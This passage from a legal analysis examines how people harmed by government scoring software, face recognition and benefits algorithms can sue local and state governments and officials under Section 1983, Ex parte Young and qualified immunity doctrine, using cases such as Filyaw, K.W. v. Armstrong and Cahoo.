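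A plaintiff who sues a local government faces a different obstacle. In Monell v. Department of Social Services (1978), women challenged New York City's rule requiring pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it. The Court held that a local government is a "person" under Section 1983 but is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A city therefore does not have to pay under Section 1983 merely because it employs the person who broke the law, whereas a private employer usually has to pay when an employee injures someone in the course of the job.

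Los Angeles County v. Humphries (2010) extended the requirement to prospective relief, so a plaintiff who wants only an injunction or a declaration must also prove a policy or custom. The Court held in Owen v. City of Independence (1980) that local governments, unlike their staff, cannot claim qualified immunity, which protects an individual official from damages unless the right was clearly established at the time.

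### When software counts as a local policy

A county commission's vote to buy a scoring system is an official act. Under Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati (1986), even a single decision can be policy if the official who made it had final authority. But buying software rarely violates anyone's rights by itself. When a lawful decision leads to a later violation, Board of County Commissioners of Bryan County v. Brown (1997) requires proof that the decision-maker disregarded a known or obvious risk of that violation. The purchase might meet that standard if the county's own trial showed that the system would cut off eligible people without notice, but probably not if the test results were good.

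The program's settings are usually better evidence of a policy. If a county sets its program to stop payment whenever a score exceeds 80 and send the notice afterwards, that is a policy in the ordinary sense, and the program applies it to everyone. A plaintiff may need only the configuration file to prove it, whereas proving a custom among caseworkers may take dozens of witnesses. She should challenge the late notice rather than the threshold, because a badly chosen threshold produces more errors, and errors alone do not violate due process.

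It also matters who chose the setting. Under City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik (1988), state law determines which officials have final authority, and a junior analyst is unlikely to be one of them. Even if nobody at the county chose the threshold, the better view is that running every case through the vendor's default for years makes that default a county custom. The county could argue that it never made a policy, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on such a case.

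Ignoring known errors can also count as policy. City of Canton v. Harris (1989) treats a failure to train staff as policy if it shows deliberate indifference to people's rights. Connick v. Thompson (2011) ordinarily requires a pattern of similar violations first, which appeal records can supply. If a county had run MiDAS, the staff warnings to the director would have been strong evidence of what the county knew. People harmed before the warnings could not have used them this way, but could have relied on the program's built-in defects, such as notices sent to abandoned accounts.

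### The Houston teachers

The Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly with software from a private company, SAS. The software estimated each teacher's effect on students' test scores, and a low estimate could contribute to a teacher losing her job. SAS kept the source code secret. Seven teachers and their union sued the district under Section 1983, claiming that they could not check the software's estimates and that the system was arbitrary and treated teachers unequally.

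In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge let only the procedural due process claim go to trial. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information SAS released. The district also admitted it would not promptly correct one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's. The judge dismissed the other constitutional claims, reasoning that a government may rationally use an imperfect measure.

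The parties settled that October. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them, and it paid $237,000 in legal fees. The case was comparatively easy under Monell because the district had adopted the scores as part of its evaluation system and could hardly blame an individual employee for them.

### Arrests after a face-recognition match

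Police cases are harder because an officer decides whether to act on the software's result. Detroit officers investigating a 2018 watch theft sent a blurry image from a shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search returned an old license photo of Robert Williams. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams from a photo lineup. In January 2020 the police arrested him in front of his family and held him for 30 hours. He sued the detective, the police chief and the city, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate who issued the warrant, and that Detroit had no policy on face recognition and had not trained officers in the technology's dangers, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him.

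Detroit settled in June 2024. It paid $300,000, according to Michigan Public (2025), and agreed to require independent evidence before an arrest, train officers, and audit its cases back to 2017. In a second suit, by Michael Oliver, the city argued in a motion that he had not proved a policy or custom, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, but it withdrew the motion and settled. Neither settlement resolves for later plaintiffs whether having no policy on a new technology counts as a policy under Monell.

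Porcha Woodruff sued after Detroit police arrested her over a 2023 carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. A police search for a woman involved in the carjacking had returned 73 candidates, which an investigator narrowed to Woodruff. The victim then picked her from a lineup that used an eight-year-old photo. The investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver, realized on seeing Woodruff that she could not be the suspect. The parties agreed in November 2024 to drop the city from the case, so the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan decided only the claims against Oliver in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025). It ruled for Oliver. The judge noted that Oliver had not at first known of evidence that would have cleared Woodruff, Michigan Public reported. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

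A pending case in Nevada has better evidence of a custom. In September 2023 a casino's face-recognition system mistook Jason Killinger for a man it had banned. A Reno officer arrested him for trespassing although his identity documents showed another name. The officer later testified that the department's custom and policy was to accept matches from reputable businesses, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In March 2026 a federal judge let Killinger add the city as a defendant. Reno did not own the software, but under Monell it could be liable for its officers' practice of relying on such matches.

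Williams's case also shows that whom a person can sue depends on which agency acts. State police ran the search, and city police made the arrest. If state police had arrested him on the same false match, he could have sued the individual officers for damages but not their agency.

### Who runs the software

Suppose a state sets up a corporation to run a benefits scoring service for its agencies, and the corporation can sue and be sued and is responsible for its own debts. After Galette, the corporation is probably not immune, even if the governor appoints its whole board. If the state moves the same servers and staff into its technology department, the service becomes part of the state and shares its immunity.

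A court may still refuse a remedy that would in effect operate against the state. Sotomayor cited Hopkins v. Clemson Agricultural College (1911), in which a landowner sued a state college over an embankment that had ruined his property. He could seek damages from the college, but an order to remove the embankment might require the state's consent because the state owned the land. Likewise, a claimant could seek damages from the scoring corporation but not an order requiring the state treasury to resume her payments.

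Several states might instead share one system. If they create a separate agency by interstate compact, Hess suggests that the agency has no immunity, though Sotomayor noted that additional considerations may apply to bodies created by two states and to unincorporated bodies. If the states only sign a contract to share code, there may be no separate body to sue, and the department that made the decision is immune.

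Counties often administer state programs. Los Angeles County does so for California's home-care program, and it claimed immunity when care workers sued for overtime. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in *Ray v. County of Los Angeles* (Justia, 2019). The workers sued under the same federal statute as the probation officers in *Alden*, who lost because their employer was the state.

A county without immunity can still argue that the policy was the state's. In Humphries, parents cleared of child abuse remained listed in a California database, and neither the state nor the county gave them a way to challenge the listing. The county argued that any fault lay in state policy, and the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the county was right. Some appeals courts accept this defense when state law left the county no choice, as the Seventh Circuit did in Bethesda Lutheran Homes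 v. Leean (1998). This leaves a gap in liability, because the state is immune and the county has no policy of its own.

| Who runs the scoring system | Immune from damages in federal court? | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| State benefits department | Yes | Needs an exception to immunity |
| State corporation that pays its own judgments | Probably not | Proof that its scoring caused the loss |
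| Agency created by an interstate compact | Probably not | Less settled law on bistate bodies |
| County applying its own rules | No | Proof that a policy or custom caused the violation |
| County bound to use the state's rules | No | The county may have had no choice |

The woman who lost her $400 a week is in the best position if a county designed the program and chose to stop payments before giving notice, because that choice is a county policy. She can then ask for every remedy she wants, including the missed payments and compensation for the eviction. Under Carey v. Piphus (1978), she must show that the lack of a fair procedure caused her losses. If a hearing would have ended her benefits anyway, she would receive only a nominal sum for being denied one. Her score was wrong, so she can argue that a hearing would have exposed the error and that she would have kept her payments and her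 home.

If the state wrote the rule and required the county to follow the score, she could lose her damages claim against the county as well as the state on the same facts. She would then need evidence of something the county chose to do, such as ignoring her complaints under a practice of never questioning the system.

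## Court orders against state officials who run automated systems

The main way to challenge a state's benefits software in federal court is a suit under Ex parte Young (1908), which asks the court to order a state official to follow federal law. The defendant must be an official with power over the decision, the violation must be ongoing and of federal law, and the order must govern future conduct.

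### The fiction in Ex parte Young

In 1907 Minnesota lowered the rates that railroads could charge and set penalties so heavy that a company could hardly risk breaking the law to test it. Railroad shareholders sued in federal court, and the judge ordered the state's attorney general, Edward Young, not to enforce the rates. Young went to state court the next day to enforce them, and the federal judge held him in contempt. He asked the Supreme Court to release him, arguing that the case was really a suit against Minnesota. The Court refused. Justice Rufus Peckham reasoned that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law is "stripped of his official or representative character" and cannot claim the state's immunity.

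Lawyers call this a fiction because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts only states. Young could violate it only by acting for Minnesota, yet the Court treated him as a private wrongdoer for purposes of immunity. Justice Harlan, who had concurred in Hans, dissented because he thought the suit was in substance against the state. He was right on that point, since the order stopped Minnesota from enforcing its own law. But the Court has kept the fiction because without it people would have few ways to make a state obey the Constitution. Section 1983 makes a similar distinction. A state is not a "person" under that statute, but a footnote in Will says that an official is one when the plaintiff seeks only prospective relief.

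In Ex parte Young, Justice Peckham had in mind an official who chose to bring a prosecution, whereas a benefits director may never have heard of a recipient whose payments a computer program stopped. The difference matters little, because a Young order governs the director's future conduct and does not require the court to find the director at fault.

### Finding an official who can change the result

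Under Young, the official must have "some connection with the enforcement" of the challenged rule. In Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson (2021), clinics challenged a Texas law that banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and left enforcement to private people, who could sue anyone who performed or assisted a banned abortion and collect at least $10,000. The clinics named a judge, a court clerk, the attorney general and several licensing officials as defendants. Five justices held that Young did not permit the claims against the judge, the clerk or the attorney general. Eight allowed the claims against the licensing officials, who appeared to have power to discipline clinics for violating the ban. The Texas Supreme Court later ruled that they had no such power, and the challenge failed.

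A court can't enjoin a computer program, so a plaintiff has to sue an official who can switch it off or pay her benefits despite it. In a benefits agency that is usually the director, even if the work is spread across several units. In *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, the plaintiffs challenged how the state ran ARChoices, which pays for home care for people who would otherwise need a nursing home. The program is part of Medicaid, the federal and state health coverage program for people with low incomes. Anyone who appealed a cut within ten days had a right to keep her care until the hearing, but the plaintiffs alleged that the agency's computers cut benefits no later than the tenth day after a notice went out. They alleged that to prevent this, staff in several units each had to fill in forms and enter data by hand, which took at least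 three business days, and that nobody checked that all of them had done it. At least 30 people allegedly lost care despite appealing on time. No junior employee could have fixed this alone, but the director was in charge of all the units, and the plaintiffs sued her along with other senior officials.

Other arrangements are harder. If a state technology department calculates the scores and a benefits department acts on them, an order against the head of technology might correct a score without restarting the payments, so a careful plaintiff names both. If a judge sets bail with the help of a risk score, Young does not allow an injunction against the judge, and the accused has to appeal instead. If a state publishes a list of suspected fraudsters that banks and landlords consult, an order against the state official cannot bind the banks and landlords. This is the closest parallel to the Texas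 law, because private parties do the harm. An injunction does bind a contractor that runs the software for the agency, because under the federal rules of procedure it also covers an official's agents once they have notice of it.

### When a violation is still going on

A Young suit can stop an ongoing violation but cannot punish a past one. Software makes the two hard to distinguish, because a program may cut off someone's payments in a second and leave them without the money for months. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven Midwestern and Plains states, has ruled both ways.

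In Arkansas, nurses once used their own judgment to decide how much care an ARChoices recipient needed. In January 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, and about half of all recipients lost services. Three years later it switched to another algorithm, the Arkansas Independent Assessment, which sorts people into tiers by their answers to a visiting nurse's questions. Ginger Elder had been receiving about 30 hours of care a week. After her new assessment, the state ended her care on 25 March 2019, although it had received her appeal by then, and she went without care for two months. Jacqueline Dearmore's hours fell from 143 a month to 103, and Benjamin Taylor's from 137 to about 87.

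The state restored all three people's care once lawyers got involved, then argued that no violation remained to stop. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in Elder v. Gillespie in December 2022. According to Midpage's summary of the decision, *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie*, the harm was likely to recur because the state reassessed recipients every year and had not changed its assessments or notices. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit* (2022) calls the case a victory that holds officials responsible. That slightly overstates the result, because the ruling let the claims go forward but did not order the state to change the algorithm or the notices.

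Gillian Filyaw's case had the opposite outcome. She enrolled in Nebraska's Medicaid program in 2020 while pregnant. On 18 April 2024 the state notified her that her coverage would end on 1 May, and the only reason it gave was "income exceeds standards". The notice did not include the state's figure for her income or the income limit. It did tell her that she could request a hearing within 90 days and would keep her coverage in the meantime if she asked before 1 May, but she did not ask. In June she sued two state officials to have her coverage restored until she received a proper notice. She alleged that Nebraska had sent identical notices to 22,000 other people.

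Judge Lavenski Smith, writing for two of the three judges in the Eighth Circuit's *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2025), held that immunity barred the suit. He reasoned that the only possible violation was the notice, which the state had sent once, and that Filyaw's loss of coverage was an effect of that act. He compared her to a professor whose claim arose when his college denied him tenure, not when he lost his job a year later. He also thought she was unlikely to receive the same notice again, because she would have to qualify for Medicaid, enroll, earn too much and then be sent another bare notice. Other courts had found ongoing violations where a state gave a person no notice or hearing, but Filyaw had passed up a chance to be heard.

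Chief Judge Steven Colloton dissented. In his view, Filyaw had never received due process, before or after the cut-off, so "the ongoing deprivation of benefits without due process is an ongoing constitutional violation". He pointed out that the majority counted the hearing as a real opportunity only by assuming that the notice was adequate, which Filyaw disputed.

The dissent has the better argument. The Supreme Court held in Verizon Maryland v. Public Service Commission of Maryland (2002) that courts should not examine the merits when they decide whether Young applies, and at this stage the judges had to accept that the notice was defective. The result is also odd compared with Elder, where the plaintiff could sue because the state had restored her benefits and might take them away again, while Filyaw, who still had no benefits, could not sue.

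Filyaw's lawyers, from the firm Milbank and the legal advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* counts six circuits (the Second, Fourth, Sixth, Seventh, Ninth and Tenth) that treat the continued withholding of property without due process as an ongoing violation, and two (the First and Eighth) that do not. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* denies that the circuits are split. The state argues that every circuit allows a suit by someone with a continuing interest in the property and forbids one by someone without it. Filyaw's lawyer had conceded in the Eighth Circuit that her complaint did not allege she was still eligible for Medicaid.

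Milbank and Nebraska Appleseed's *Reply in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* answers that she could not honestly allege this, because the notice left out the figures she needed. That argument is strong, and it is stronger for a secret scoring formula than for an income limit. The reply also notes that the plaintiffs in the main Seventh Circuit case, Sherwood v. Marchiori (2023), had found jobs and were no longer eligible for unemployment benefits when they sued, but won on this point anyway. The courts do disagree, though the six-to-two count makes the split look neater than it is. The Ninth Circuit discussed only whether the relief was prospective. The Sixth Circuit, in a case about a coffee shop's license, treated the unfair-procedure claim as complete once the state had revoked the license.

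The Supreme Court denied review in *Filyaw v. Corsi* on 20 January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog. A denial sets no precedent, so for now a person's chances in court depend on where she lives.

Seven months later, in *Holmes v. Bax* (2026), the Eighth Circuit came closer to Colloton's view, though on a different legal question. Missouri automatically denied food benefits to anyone who had not completed an interview within 30 days, even if the person had tried to arrange one. Mary Holmes called at least eleven times in a month and sat through holds of more than two hours without reaching anyone. Judge Bobby Shepherd, who had joined the majority in Filyaw, wrote that going without the food assistance to which applicants were entitled "is ongoing harm". He was deciding whether they had standing, meaning a real enough stake in the case to sue, not whether Young applied. But it is hard to see why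 a denial should count as ongoing for standing and finished for Young, and future plaintiffs in the circuit are likely to quote him.

### Future payments and past ones

In Edelman v. Jordan (1974), Illinois officials had missed federal deadlines for processing applications for aid to aged, blind and disabled people. A lower court ordered them to meet the deadlines from then on and to pay the benefits they had wrongly withheld. The Supreme Court left the first order in place but struck down the second by five votes to four. It accepted that obeying the first would cost money, but called this an "ancillary effect" on the treasury that Young permits. The test is therefore whether a payment makes up for a past breach, whatever its size.

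Idaho's experience shows how much it can cost a state to comply with a court order that sovereign immunity permits. The state's Medicaid program for adults with developmental disabilities gives each person a yearly budget for care at home. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how software set that budget. An assessor visited, filled in about six pages on needs such as feeding and toileting, and entered the answers in a form. The software started from a constant and added or subtracted dollars for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted for the other answers to reach a final budget.

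In July 2011 the state changed the constant from $54,965.65, gave the answers different weights, and dropped some of them, including whether the person needed help with mobility. Many budgets fell, and the notices gave the new amount without explaining why it was lower. The officer who heard appeals could send a case back to the agency but could not raise a budget. Twelve people sued the director, another official and the department on 18 January 2012. On 3 February the court ordered the state to restore their services, and in March 2014 it extended the protection to everyone in the program.

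Idaho argued on appeal that restoring the old budgets amounted to compensating people for past losses. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) because the order applied only to future services and did not compensate anyone for services already lost. The order was worth about $30 million a year in Medicaid assistance, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. But people outside the original group of plaintiffs who had lost services in the fall of 2011 got nothing from the injunction for the two and a half years before the court extended it to them. Immunity prevented them from recovering what they lost in that period, which for some may have been the larger loss.

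In 2016 the court went beyond the notices and held that the formula itself was too unreliable and arbitrary to satisfy due process. This is unusual, since a wrong result after a fair procedure doesn't normally violate due process, but the evidence against this formula was strong. The state started with 3,512 people's records and used only 733 of them, or 21%, to build the formula. (The court put the unused share at 66%, apparently leaving out the first 1,300 records that the state discarded.) The state itself estimated that the formula would give up to 15% of participants too little. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People who ask for reconsideration are not a random sample, so the formula's overall error rate was probably lower, but the state had never measured it.

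### When the agency replaces the model

Green v. Mansour (1985) deals with a violation that ends while the case is still in court. Michigan families claimed that the state was miscalculating their welfare benefits under federal law. Congress then amended the law, and nobody disputed that Michigan complied with the new version. The families still wanted a declaration that the earlier calculations had been illegal. The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four, because there was no ongoing violation to stop and the declaration would mainly have helped the families claim past benefits in state court.

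An agency can change software much faster than Congress can change a statute, so this problem will come up often. If the agency switches off its scoring model a month after receiving the complaint, restarts the plaintiff's payments and fixes its notices, her case probably ends under Green without even a ruling that the old model was unlawful. Her one good reply is that Michigan could not go back to the old rules, because Congress had repealed them, but an agency that retires a model by choice can bring it back. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List during his lawsuit, and the Supreme Court required it to show that it could not reasonably be expected to put him back on for the same reasons. Fikre was about mootness (whether a live dispute remains), not state immunity. An agency could argue that the same burden does not apply under Young, but it is hard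 to see a good reason for the difference.

If the agency adopts a new model but keeps sending notices without reasons, the violation continues. Arkansas changed algorithms in 2019, and complaints about lost care went on. The hardest case is when the agency retires the model but lets its old decisions stand, so the plaintiff still receives nothing because of the retired model's score. Most of the circuits counted in Filyaw would probably call that an ongoing violation, but the Eighth Circuit might not.

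Whether an injunction remains effective depends largely on how the plaintiff's lawyers word it. An injunction against "version 3" of a program becomes useless when the agency installs version 4. The Idaho injunction instead prohibited the state from cutting anyone's services until it had sent a court-approved notice and offered a hearing, so it applied no matter how often the state revised its formula.

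Getting a lawful formula took far longer than stopping the cuts. Idaho settled in 2017 and promised a new tool, with the goal of having it within two years. Under Frew v. Hawkins (2004), federal courts can enforce such settlements against state officials once a judge has made them part of a court order. The state picked a commercial assessment, but its publisher would not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge said that withholding the manual from them throughout the process was "antithetical to principles of due process". The publisher then stopped working with the state, which had to start again. The court could tell Idaho what kind of tool it was allowed to use, but Young gave it no power over the publisher, which was not a party to the case.

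Idaho was almost three years past a court-ordered deadline when the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho decided *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025). Judge B. Lynn Winmill held the department in contempt, though he thought it a close call, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the state was still choosing an assessment tool that September. In the meantime, people in the program could use their earlier budgets if those were higher, which reduced the harm from the delay.

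### State AI laws do not count

If a state statute requires a caseworker to review every score before the agency stops a payment, and the agency ignores that requirement, a federal court cannot order the director to comply. In Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman (1984), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities had won an order based on state law. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the purpose of Young is to keep federal law supreme, and that this purpose is absent when only state law is at stake. He wrote that it was "difficult to think of a greater intrusion on state sovereignty" than a federal judge telling state officials how to follow state law.

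Pennhurst matters more as states pass laws on government AI, because those laws may well be stricter than the Constitution. A clear notice and a prompt hearing may satisfy due process, even if no human reviews the score beforehand. A plaintiff who wants to enforce a stricter state rule has to go to state court, if the state allows the suit, and may have to run two lawsuits over the same decision.

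State law can still help a plaintiff indirectly. In K.W., the Ninth Circuit relied on Idaho's statutes and regulations to decide that participants were entitled to services up to the value of their budgets. That entitlement was property, so the federal Constitution controlled how the state could take it away. Idaho argued that nobody could expect a budget to last beyond a year, since state rules required a new calculation every year. The court replied that a state cannot narrow a property right by citing its procedures for removing it. On this reasoning, a rule requiring a program to rescore everyone annually does not make each year's benefit a new grant that the state is free to withhold.

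### The right to bring the suit

A plaintiff who gets past immunity still needs a cause of action. In the Sixth Circuit's *T.M., Next Friend of H.C. v. DeWine* (2022), immunity did not bar a claim for future foster-care payments from Ohio, but the plaintiffs lost because they did not qualify for the payments. Other plaintiffs lose because the statute they rely on gives them no right to sue.

This happens often with Medicaid, which Congress runs by attaching conditions to federal money. Idaho's health director, Richard Armstrong, lost *K.W.* in the Ninth Circuit in June 2015. Two months earlier, he had won *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center, Inc.* (2015) in the U.S. Supreme Court, where care providers sought an injunction to raise the state's payment rates. Without relying on immunity, the Court held that neither the Constitution's Supremacy Clause nor courts' general power to issue injunctions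 let the providers enforce that part of the Medicaid Act.

*Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) also narrowed when people can sue under Section 1983. South Carolina had excluded Planned Parenthood from Medicaid, and a patient sued under a provision that lets recipients choose any qualified provider. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that she could not enforce the provision. Individuals can enforce a right under a funding statute only if Congress created it in clear rights-creating terms, and the Court thought such statutes would rarely meet that standard. The Eighth Circuit had reached the same result on the same provision in *Planned Parenthood of AR, etc. v. Cindy Gillespie* (2017).

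For people challenging software, the main concern is the provision requiring states to offer Medicaid applicants a fair hearing. The plaintiffs in K.W. relied on it, and the Ninth Circuit assumed that they could because Idaho had not argued otherwise. After Medina, a state almost certainly would. Losing that claim would hurt plaintiffs, since the Medicaid regulations specify when a notice is due and require it to give reasons, while due process leaves more open to dispute. Medina does not affect the constitutional claim, because the Fourteenth Amendment is not a condition on federal money. Someone whose benefits stop without an adequate notice or hearing would do better to lead with due process in her complaint and add the funding statute as a secondary claim.

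### What the claimant can get

The woman who lost $400 a week should sue the director of the state's benefits agency in the director's official capacity. She should allege that the agency is still withholding her benefit without due process, that she remains eligible, and that the score was wrong. Filyaw did not allege that she remained eligible, and Nebraska accepts in its brief that a plaintiff who alleges a present right to benefits may be able to sue.

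| What she wants | Likely result in federal court | Why |
|---|---|---|
| $400 a week from the date of the order | Probably yes in most circuits, less certain in the First and Eighth | The agency is still withholding the benefit, and the order runs forward |
| A declaration that the cut-off was unlawful | Only alongside relief for a continuing violation | Green |
| The $8,000 in missed payments | No | Edelman |
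| The $1,500 tax refund | Probably not, though the court could stop further seizures | The state has already taken the money |
| Compensation for the eviction | No | Damages for a past harm |

Even the first line does not guarantee permanent benefits. The usual order would require the agency to pay her until it gives her proper notice and a hearing. If she loses at a fair hearing, the payments can stop again. In the Eighth Circuit, her chances also depend on what the agency sent her twenty weeks ago. If it never offered a hearing, she resembles the plaintiffs in other circuits whom the Filyaw majority distinguished. If it sent a bare notice with appeal instructions and she did nothing, her position is close to Filyaw's, apart from the allegation that she is still eligible.

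The plaintiff should ask for a preliminary injunction immediately, because she cannot use this kind of suit to recover money she loses before the order. (Congress has allowed more recovery of back payments from federal agencies.) Courts normally refuse preliminary injunctions over lost money because a plaintiff can recover it at the end of the case. Here immunity prevents that recovery, so she can argue that her loss is irreparable. The Eleventh Circuit accepted this reasoning in Odebrecht Construction v. Secretary, Florida Department of Transportation (2013). In Idaho the first temporary order came 16 days after the complaint. At that speed she would lose only two or three more payments.

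## Damages from individual officials

A federal court cannot order the state to pay the claimant's $8,000 in missed benefits or compensate her for the eviction, but she can seek that money from the responsible officials in a personal-capacity suit, where state immunity does not protect them. She must show that a particular official personally violated her rights and that earlier law had made the violation clear. People whom Michigan accused of fraud through MiDAS tried for six years to prove both against the agency's leaders and lost.

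### Why state immunity does not apply

In Hafer v. Melo (1991), employees dismissed by Pennsylvania's auditor general, Barbara Hafer, sued her for damages. She pointed out that a state official sued in an official capacity is not a "person" under Section 1983, and argued that she had dismissed them in that capacity. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected her argument, because "official capacity" describes whom the plaintiff is really suing, not what the official was doing at the time. On Hafer's reading, almost no state official could owe damages under Section 1983, because it only covers people who were using state authority.

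States often promise to pay such judgments for their employees. Because the promise is voluntary, it does not normally extend the state's immunity to the employee. But in Luder v. Endicott (2001), the Seventh Circuit dismissed a suit in which state prison workers sought unpaid wages from their supervisors personally, because in practice the state would have had to pay. A large group of claimants demanding years of benefits from one director could face the same objection, though one woman seeking $8,000 probably would not.

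### The two conditions

In Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009), a Pakistani man detained after the September 11 attacks sued the attorney general and the director of the FBI over his treatment. The Supreme Court held that each official is liable only for "his or her own misconduct", and courts apply the same rule to state officials. In the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, a supervisor must at least have implicitly authorized, approved or knowingly acquiesced in the violation. Failing to act is not enough by itself, but a supervisor who abandons a specific duty while knowing that the department has broken down can be liable.

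Qualified immunity sets the other condition. Under Harlow v. Fitzgerald (1982), an official owes no damages unless the conduct violated a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known. The plaintiff does not need a case with identical facts, but earlier decisions must have put the question "beyond debate". Since Pearson v. Callahan (2009), judges may decide that a right was not clearly established without deciding whether the official violated it.

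### The first Cahoo appeal

Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued nineteen agency employees and three contractors in 2017. Six of the officials appealed after the trial judge refused to dismiss the case. They argued that no court had held that an official violates due process by failing to stop using a computer system that performs badly.

In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), Judge Clay rejected that argument for a unanimous Sixth Circuit panel. He reasoned that the right to a hearing before losing benefits or wages was about fifty years old, and that requiring an earlier case with nearly identical facts would give officials "a roadmap for evasion" whenever they adopted new technology. The officials also blamed the software, MiDAS, for the false findings. Clay answered that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that the officials had enforced what it produced.

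The panel granted the officials qualified immunity on two other claims. The plaintiffs argued that the agency had irrationally treated them worse than earlier claimants, whose cases people had reviewed. This equal protection claim failed because the agency had applied one bad policy to everyone instead of singling out the plaintiffs. That reasoning will defeat most such claims about software, which usually treats a whole population alike. The Fourth Amendment claim, about seizing money without a warrant, failed because earlier decisions had allowed some seizures that did not invade anyone's privacy.

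At this stage the judges had to accept the complaint as true, including its allegation that all six officials knew most of the fraud findings were wrong, but the plaintiffs still had to prove that allegation.

### What the evidence showed about each official

By 2021 the plaintiffs had questioned the officials under oath, and their lawyer had conceded that the 93% error rate in the complaint came from news articles published in 2016 and 2017. Those articles could not show what anyone at the agency knew when it accused these plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan then considered each official separately.

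| Official | Role | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton Tierney | Led the MiDAS project | Already out of the case, because the complaint alleged little beyond his job |
| Sharon Moffett-Massey | Agency director from April 2014 | Trial over the forms and the logic trees |
| Stephen Geskey | Head of policies and procedures | Trial over the forms only |
| Shemin Blundell | Worked on MiDAS's development, then ran collections | Dismissed, no evidence that she shaped the defective parts |
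| Doris Mitchell | Sent bankrupt claimants' files to the state's lawyers | Dismissed, clerical work without knowledge of the defects |
| Debra Singleton | Ran the unit that collected overpayments | Dismissed, no part in the fraud findings |

Moffett-Massey was not liable for the automatic findings themselves. The system was already running when she arrived, and she turned off the automatic findings after staff reported problems. But her name was on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by". She testified that the agency knew by 2013 or 2014 that the forms might be deficient, and the court found no sign that she had changed them.

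Geskey, a lawyer, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the logic trees, though the record was unclear about whether he had told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. The judge ruled that Geskey could not be responsible for a feature he had opposed and had no power to remove. The forms, however, had gone through Geskey after a team under another manager, Susan Easton, drafted them and the legal department reviewed them. They then went to the director. Geskey admitted that he had not personally checked whether certain forms were legally sufficient.

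The judge also denied both leaders qualified immunity. The questionnaire referred to a "question of eligibility" without giving the facts behind the agency's suspicion, and he thought the law had long required more than that. An official can appeal such a denial before trial, so the case returned to the Sixth Circuit.

### Why the leaders won in 2023

By then the trial judge had declined to let the case proceed as a class action, and four plaintiffs remained. None had lost benefits they were still receiving. Chief Judge Sutton wrote for a two-to-one majority in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that this changed the case.

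In Sutton's account, the agency had sent all four a questionnaire and notices, given them 30 days to protest, and allowed several levels of appeal. The state took their money or refused them new benefits only months or years later. In Goldberg, by contrast, the state stopped welfare payments before any hearing. Sutton found no decision holding that procedures like Michigan's were inadequate, and several suggesting the opposite. In Herrada v. City of Detroit (2001), for example, the Sixth Circuit had upheld notices that might have contained false information, partly because they offered a hearing and a telephone number.

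The plaintiffs also complained that notices had gone to dormant accounts and old addresses. Sutton replied that nobody had presented evidence connecting Moffett-Massey or Geskey to the delivery of the notices, and that the court could not deny them immunity "based on actions that they did not take". He also criticized MiDAS, writing that it made no sense to let a computer program make findings about a claimant's intent.

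Judge Alice Batchelder dissented. She thought the state had deprived the plaintiffs of property when it issued the fraud determination, because that document disqualified them from benefits and demanded repayment and a penalty. In her view, a later appeal could not replace a hearing before the determination, and the only earlier step was a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". She would have let a jury decide whether the two leaders were directly responsible for the defects or had refused to correct them. She compared the director's testimony to that of Sergeant Schultz, the television prison guard who insists that he knows nothing. Moffett-Massey had final authority over the whole agency, knew what the forms contained, and had left them unchanged.

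Sutton's view of the timing is reasonable, since the determination became final only if the claimant did not protest within 30 days. But a chance to protest helps only people who learn of it in time, and the plaintiffs said they had not, although there was evidence that some of them had opened their online accounts. The telephone number was little help either, because auditors found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls unanswered. The majority relied on the appeal process to excuse the forms. It then set aside the failures that could make an appeal useless, because no evidence tied those failures to these two defendants. Iqbal permits that separation, but as a result no judge or jury assessed the procedure as the claimants had experienced it.

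The majority also declined to decide whether the forms violated the Constitution, so a director who used the same forms today, with the same delay before collection, could still argue that no case clearly forbids them.

### A decision spread over many people

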